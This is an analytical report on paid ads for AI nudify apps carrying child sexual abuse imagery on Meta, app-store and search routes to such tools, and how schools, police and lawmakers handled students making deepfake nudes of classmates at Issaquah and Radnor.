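In September, Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* identified 332 advertisements containing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), most of them made by altering a photograph of a child with AI. Some of the photographs showed real children. 298 of the advertisements led to AI image or video apps, and 182 led to apps in Apple's store that the researchers confirmed could nudify people or place them in sexual videos. The researchers reported everything they found to the National Center for Missing and Exploited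 Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

They also reported 129 of the advertisements, all still running, to Meta through its ordinary reporting tool. Meta took at least a week to review the reports. It answered that 73 of the advertisements did not break its rules and that it had already removed the other 56. It took down one advertisement but approved an identical copy.

Meta removed the remaining 149 advertisements within hours of the researchers contacting it directly with their findings. It also corrected its records for 113 advertisements, which had cited rules on adult content or given only a general reason. Meta was therefore able and willing to act, but its normal reporting system had not produced the same result.

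A change in priorities does not easily explain these failures. In January 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta's automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, including child sexual exploitation. In August 2026, after WIRED showed Meta the first 53 of these advertisements, the company said that many predated a new detection system. The researchers found hundreds more that ran later.

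The day after the report, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Meta stop running such advertisements. In *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Chiu (2026) gave the company 28 days to explain how the advertisements had passed review, and asked whether it had met its own legal duty to report such material once it knew of it. The researchers' reports do not fulfil that duty for Meta.

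### Whether Meta gains from removing them late

Katie Paul, the Tech Transparency Project's director, argues that Meta could stop these advertisements before they run but would lose revenue by doing so. She told Indicator that by the time Meta removes them, "they have already run, reached users, and padded the company's revenue". Meta told Indicator that the audit showed criminals adapting their tactics to get around moderation, and that it would review the advertisements.

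Advertisers do adapt, as CrushAI did by changing pages and domains. But adaptation does not easily explain 5,909 advertisements for domains or publishers Meta already knew about, unless their operators had disguised where the links led. It is an even weaker explanation for why Meta approved identical copies.

Paul's argument has a weakness too. Nobody outside Meta knows how much it earns from nudify advertisements, but the amount is probably tiny for a company with revenue of about $200 billion in 2025. Meta seems very unlikely to want these advertisers.

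The argument about the agencies is stronger. Meta's Chinese revenue reached $18.35 billion in 2024. According to the Tech Transparency Project's summary, Reuters reported from internal documents that Meta attributed about 19% of that revenue to scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Reuters also reported that Meta exempts the agencies' accounts from some enforcement and does not act immediately when its automated systems flag their advertisements. If so, Meta has accepted a known amount of rule-breaking to protect a much larger business, and nudify advertisements benefit from that.

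This would explain GatherOne better than CrushAI, which used a network of its own accounts. For CrushAI, the more likely explanation is that Meta did not want to spend more on ad review or slow down approval for other advertisers.

### Other ways to find the tools

Even if Meta's ad review caught every nudify ad, most of the large nudify services would stay in business. The services that advertise on Meta are usually small, with tens of thousands of visits or downloads, according to Indicator (2026). The most popular nudify services get many of their users through adult websites and content creators, and seem to have a steady supply of returning customers.

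CrushAI's four domains received about 263,000 visits in December 2024. In October 2025, one of the best-known nudify services received 1.98 million visits on its main domain, and ten leading sites together received more than 10 million. Those ten sites' combined traffic had grown by 4% over six months that included Meta's lawsuit and the introduction of its new detection tools.

404 Media also covered an ISD study that found web search was the easiest way to reach nudify tools. When the researchers searched Google, Yahoo and Bing for "deepnude", "nudify" and "undress app", each search engine returned at least one result leading to such a tool among the first 20.

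The study also counted 410,592 mentions of the tools online between June 2020 and July 2025. About 70% were on X. ISD attributes a large spike in 2023 to suspected automated advertising, so the count is a better measure of promotion than of use. The tools may have become harder to find through app-store search, since ISD's searches in June 2026 no longer returned the nudify apps it had found in both stores in March.

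This counts against 404 Media's broader claim that the harm comes mainly through the big social platforms. CrushAI was a minor service by traffic, and blocking its advertisements would not have stopped anyone already looking for a nudify app. But people search for these tools only if they already know they exist, and an Instagram advertisement can show a teenager how one works on a video much like the ones his classmates post.

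## Students who made AI nudes of classmates

404 Media has covered two school cases at length, one at Issaquah High School near Seattle in 2023 and one at Radnor High School near Philadelphia in 2025. The criminal law changed a great deal between the two cases, much more than the arguments about what a school should do.

### Issaquah High School, 2023

In the autumn of 2023, a 14-year-old boy at Issaquah used a nudify website to make fake nudes of girls in his school. 404 Media's *What Was She Supposed to Report?* (February 2024), which is based on a police report, says there were around seven victims. Valley Record's *Schools navigate the new world of explicit AI-generated images* (2024) reports at least six, aged 14 and 15. The boy used photographs from Instagram, other social media and school events. Students shared the fake nudes on Snapchat and showed them at the lunch table.

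According to the police report, the boy told friends he had found an app for "naked AI" on TikTok. He then opened the tool in his phone's browser and showed them how it worked.

School staff heard about the images on 17 or 18 October (the police chief and the principal gave different dates). On Thursday 19 October the assistant principal interviewed the boy, who admitted making some of them. She found none on his phone. The police learned of the case on Friday from a parent who had got little information from the school, and two more parents then contacted them.

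On Monday a detective asked the assistant principal why she had not reported the matter, and she asked what she was supposed to report. The detective told her that she was a mandatory reporter, legally required to tell the authorities about suspected child abuse. She replied that she had a few things to finish first, and that it had all happened on Friday, which left no time. She also said the police would need a search warrant to see the school's records. The school contacted Child Protective Services, the state's child welfare agency, on Tuesday afternoon, after detectives reminded staff again of their duty to report.

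The district disagreed with the police about that duty. It said its lawyers had advised that it need not report fake images to the police, and that it had told Child Protective Services only "out of an abundance of caution", according to Singer (2024), in *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools*. The lawyers' advice had some basis, since Washington's reporting law covered sexual exploitation but did not mention fabricated images. But under the district's own procedure, staff did not have to verify abuse before reporting it and were encouraged to call the agency to discuss a case. The assistant principal had an admission by Thursday afternoon, so the procedure favored calling that day, whatever the law required.

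The school had also assigned its inquiry to one of the victims, a staff member depicted in a fake nude that students had circulated. This was unfair to the staff member and gave anyone unhappy with the outcome a reason to call the inquiry biased.

404 Media did not publish the full police report. The police had redacted it, but the reporters judged that enough detail remained to identify individual students.

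In November 2023 the police chief saw "zero indication" that the prosecutor would not press charges, according to Issaquah Reporter's *Issaquah teen distributes AI-generated nude photos of female students*. PetaPixel's *Police Report Reveals How Deepfake Nude Photos Took Over a High School* relays 404 Media's account that police later referred the case, citing probable cause for cyber harassment, but the prosecutor declined to charge the boy. The school temporarily expelled him, and he had returned by April 2024.

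### Radnor High School, 2025

On 2 or 3 December 2025 (accounts differ), five ninth-grade girls at Radnor heard that a boy in their year had made sexual videos of them. *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* (Cole, 2026) reports that he allegedly used a paid app from Apple's store to put their faces onto nude bodies, then sent the videos to friends. He messaged those friends that he had spent "250" on the app. If he meant dollars paid through the store, Apple received between $37.50 and $75, based on the 15 to 30% commission given in Pixel Envy's blog post of the same title about Cole's story.

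School officials counted two tips about the images to Safe2Say, Pennsylvania's anonymous hotline for school threats and bullying, according to *Mom, they think I'm lying* (O'Halloran, 2026). The girls' parents also emailed the school to ask for an investigation and support for their daughters.

The families say the school handled the girls badly from the start. A male assistant principal interviewed at least one of them alone, although parents had asked the school to contact them first. One mother says the principal treated the matter as her daughter's word against the boys'. The school offered to let the girls leave class early and eat lunch alone. That would have kept them away from the boys, but they would have missed class time and lunch with their friends.

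In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026), district spokeswoman Theji Brennan said administrators had contacted the police and child welfare authorities on the same day they spoke with the families. She added that the school had given students access to a counsellor and a social worker, and that it could share only limited information about minors.

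### What the police found and what they announced

The police never obtained a video. In December, their chief, Chris Flanagan, spoke of "the rumor mill exploding vs. reality" and asked anyone with a copy to come forward (O'Halloran, 2025, *New details about reported AI-generated video of Radnor High School students*).

Parents say the police told them the boy had admitted making videos of the girls dancing in bikinis. The app was gone from his phone and the videos were not on it. The parents did not believe these were the only videos he had made, because other students had described much more explicit ones to one of the girls.

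The Tech Transparency Project later tested the app the families named and found that one feature could put a woman in bikinis or lingerie and another could make her topless. The app could therefore have produced what the boy admitted to, and at least some of what the girls had heard about.

Police in Radnor told parents that they had not subpoenaed the app's developer or any social media company. In Council Rock, another Pennsylvania district, police investigating a similar case in 2025 subpoenaed Snapchat and obtained images. Parents there say the data also revealed that a second boy was involved. A subpoena might have produced nothing in Radnor, but because police didn't try one, the lack of videos is weak evidence about what the videos showed.

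On 16 January 2026 the district told families, in a message it had written with the police, that a student had used an app outside school hours to make pictures of classmates "move and dance", and that no evidence shared with the police "depicted anything inappropriate". A week later the police announced that they had investigated the possible use of AI to make "non-consensual sexualized imagery of numerous juveniles" and had charged a juvenile with harassment.

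Both statements may be literally true. The police had no video, and they could have based a harassment charge on the boy's admission and what other students told them. But a parent who read only the first message would have concluded that nothing sexual had happened. Brennan said that nobody had found the alleged images and that Flanagan had also signed the message. Flanagan declined to explain the difference between the two statements.

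It is also unclear how far the videos spread. The district says neither its inquiry nor the police's found evidence that anyone had shared them. In one copy of Cole's story, the videos themselves passed from teenager to teenager, but in the text quoted by Pixel Envy, only "word of the videos" spread.

### Whether it happened at school

Parents wanted the district to open an investigation under Title IX, the US law against sex discrimination in education, which also covers sexual harassment. They say the district told them to file their own complaints and kept repeating that the conduct happened off campus.

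One mother answered that her daughter knew the boy only through school and was struggling there every day. This is a good reason for the school to help her, though it does not settle whether the district could punish something a student did at home. But parents also told Cole that boys had been showing the images at Radnor's lunch tables for weeks, and the boy said he was writing to his friends about the app from a school-issued device. If the parents are right about the lunch tables, some of the harassment happened at school, and the district could have acted on that part without claiming authority over students' homes.

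On 21 April 2026 the school board banned the nonconsensual use of generative AI to make, share or solicit sexualised content about another person, and classed it as sexual harassment. The board left the off-campus question to a separate regulation, which was not yet available at the time of the vote, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district has banned ‘nonconsensual use of generative AI’* (2026). A victim's mother welcomed the changes but objected that they did not specify what support victims could expect. It is therefore unclear whether the new policy would have changed much in December.

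### What the law covered

The prosecutor declined the Issaquah case, although the police had a confession and several witnesses. The reason may have been Washington's law on sexually explicit images of minors, which the head of the state's association of prosecutors told Crosscut (2024) had a "loophole" for pictures altered with a real person's face.

Lawmakers closed the gap in the law within months. The state House passed a bill on fabricated sexual images 95 to 0 and the Senate passed it 49 to 0, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SHB 1999* (2024). The governor signed it in March 2024. The television station KIRO 7 pointed out that the law could not apply to what the boy had already done.

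Pennsylvania had passed laws in 2024 and 2025 that treated AI-made sexual images of minors as child sexual abuse material and made harmful digital forgeries a crime, but in the Radnor case the police did not have the images.

In another Pennsylvania case, two boys at Lancaster Country Day School made hundreds of fake nudes, and prosecutors charged each with 59 counts of sexual abuse of children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024). The boys admitted the charges, and in March 2026 a court sentenced them to probation and ordered $12,000 in restitution. The outcome of the Radnor charge is not public, because juvenile proceedings are usually confidential.

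### Who had to report

The Lancaster case also showed a gap in schools' duty to report. School staff knew about the images for months without telling the proper authorities, and prosecutors concluded that they could not charge the school. Pennsylvania required school staff to report child abuse, but the state's definition of abuse did not cover children who share sexual deepfakes of other children, according to the office of Senator James Malone, who proposed changing the definition.

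The gap was still there when the Radnor girls came forward. If Brennan's account is right, the district did more than the law clearly required and acted faster than Issaquah had.

In late October 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed a bill to close the gap. The law requires mandated reporters to tell the state's child abuse hotline about any child sexual abuse material they learn of, including material made by a minor, and the state will pass the reports to law enforcement, according to Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026). It takes effect 90 days after signing, in late January 2027, according to WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026).

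Evidence may disappear while a school waits for proof. The assistant principal in Issaquah found no images on the boy's phone, and in Radnor the app had disappeared before the police could examine it. Parents in Council Rock say administrators took five days to call the police, and the families still wonder what the boys deleted in that time. But schools also have reasons to be careful, since an accusation may be false and a police report is serious for a 14-year-old.

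A school that reports an incident promptly still has to decide how to treat the students involved. At Beverly Vista Middle School in California, administrators contacted the police and wrote to every parent in the district. Two weeks later, the school board approved expelling five students. Council Rock transferred two boys to another school only after their cases had ended and a lawyer for the girls' families had sent formal demands.

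### How the students found the tools

Neither case, as reported, shows that an advertisement on Instagram or Facebook led a student to a nudify app. The Issaquah boy named TikTok, but it is unclear from his reported words whether he saw a paid advertisement, an ordinary video or a comment. In Radnor, it is known where the boy bought the app, but not how he first heard of it. Cole writes that similar apps advertise on Instagram and TikTok, so the boy may have seen an advertisement, but this does not show that one led him to buy the app.

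The cases support 404 Media's argument about mainstream companies better than they support its narrower claim about advertising, because neither boy had to search obscure sites for a tool. One found his on TikTok, took pictures from Instagram and used an ordinary web browser, and the other bought his from Apple.

Flanagan had publicly named the app used in the Radnor case by 10 December 2025 and said that it carried an 18+ label, which evidently did not stop a ninth-grader from using it. In tests published in April 2026, an App Store search for adult AI tools still returned an advertisement for the app. Pixel Envy reports that Apple removed it only after those tests. The blog also lists warning signs that Apple could have noticed earlier, including a developer website that was little more than a placeholder.

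Apple said it does not show App Store advertisements to children under 13 or let advertisers target users aged 13 to 17, according to 9to5Mac's *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users*. Apple's rules may still allow a 14-year-old to see an advertisement that is not aimed at any age group.

Better evidence on how students find these tools comes from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to combat child sexual abuse. It surveyed 1,200 young people in September and October 2024. Of those who had made deepfake imagery of other people, 71% said they had found the technology on social media and 53% through a search engine, according to Education Week (2025). These percentages are imprecise because the makers were presumably a small part of the sample, and "social media" includes friends' posts as well as advertisements. Still, the result fits what the Issaquah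 boy said and suggests that removing the advertisements would leave many students with another way to find the tools.

### How common it is

The one-in-ten figure that Maiberg cited comes from an earlier Thorn survey of 1,040 American minors aged 9 to 17, conducted in 2023 and reported in *1 in 10 Minors Say Peers Have Used AI to Generate Nudes* (2024). It is the share who knew of a case, not the share who had made a fake nude. At Radnor, which has a little more than 1,000 students, it seemed to the girls by the next morning that the whole school had heard. A survey there that week might have found that nearly everyone knew of a case, even if only one student had made the videos.

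A 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media, covered 1,314 American teenagers aged 13 to 17. Fowler reports in *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* that 44% had seen fake nudes or other sexualised AI imagery, and nearly one in five had made it or knew someone who had. Of those who had made it or knew someone who had, nearly two-thirds said the images involved people they knew personally.

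Thorn's figure of one in ten and the second survey's one in five are not directly comparable, because the second survey left out younger children, counted the makers themselves and included imagery of strangers. Taking two-thirds of one in five gives about one teenager in eight who had made sexual AI images of people they knew or knew someone who had. That is close to Thorn's figure, so the two surveys give little evidence of a rise or a fall.

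Only 20% of the teenagers had discussed the subject with a trusted adult. Schools have hesitated to raise it, partly because students could learn from the lesson that nudify apps exist. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who has studied AI-made child sexual abuse material, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some children might "make a beeline for it". She thought the publicity around sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok might have made teaching students about the apps the better choice anyway. She also said the problem was not yet at "epidemic levels" in schools.

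Counts of known incidents are far smaller than the surveys suggest. In April 2026, WIRED's *The Deepfake Nudes Crisis in Schools Is Much Worse Than You Thought* reported nearly 90 affected schools and 600 students worldwide. Indicator, which made the count with WIRED, lists 88 incidents in 28 countries and more than 640 children. Many of the news stories behind the list do not give a number of victims, and the list misses cases that schools handle quietly. UNICEF estimates that sexual deepfakes have victimised as many as 1.2 million children in 11 countries. That estimate is not limited to schools, but the difference is so large that the list is more useful for comparing how schools respond than for judging how often this happens.
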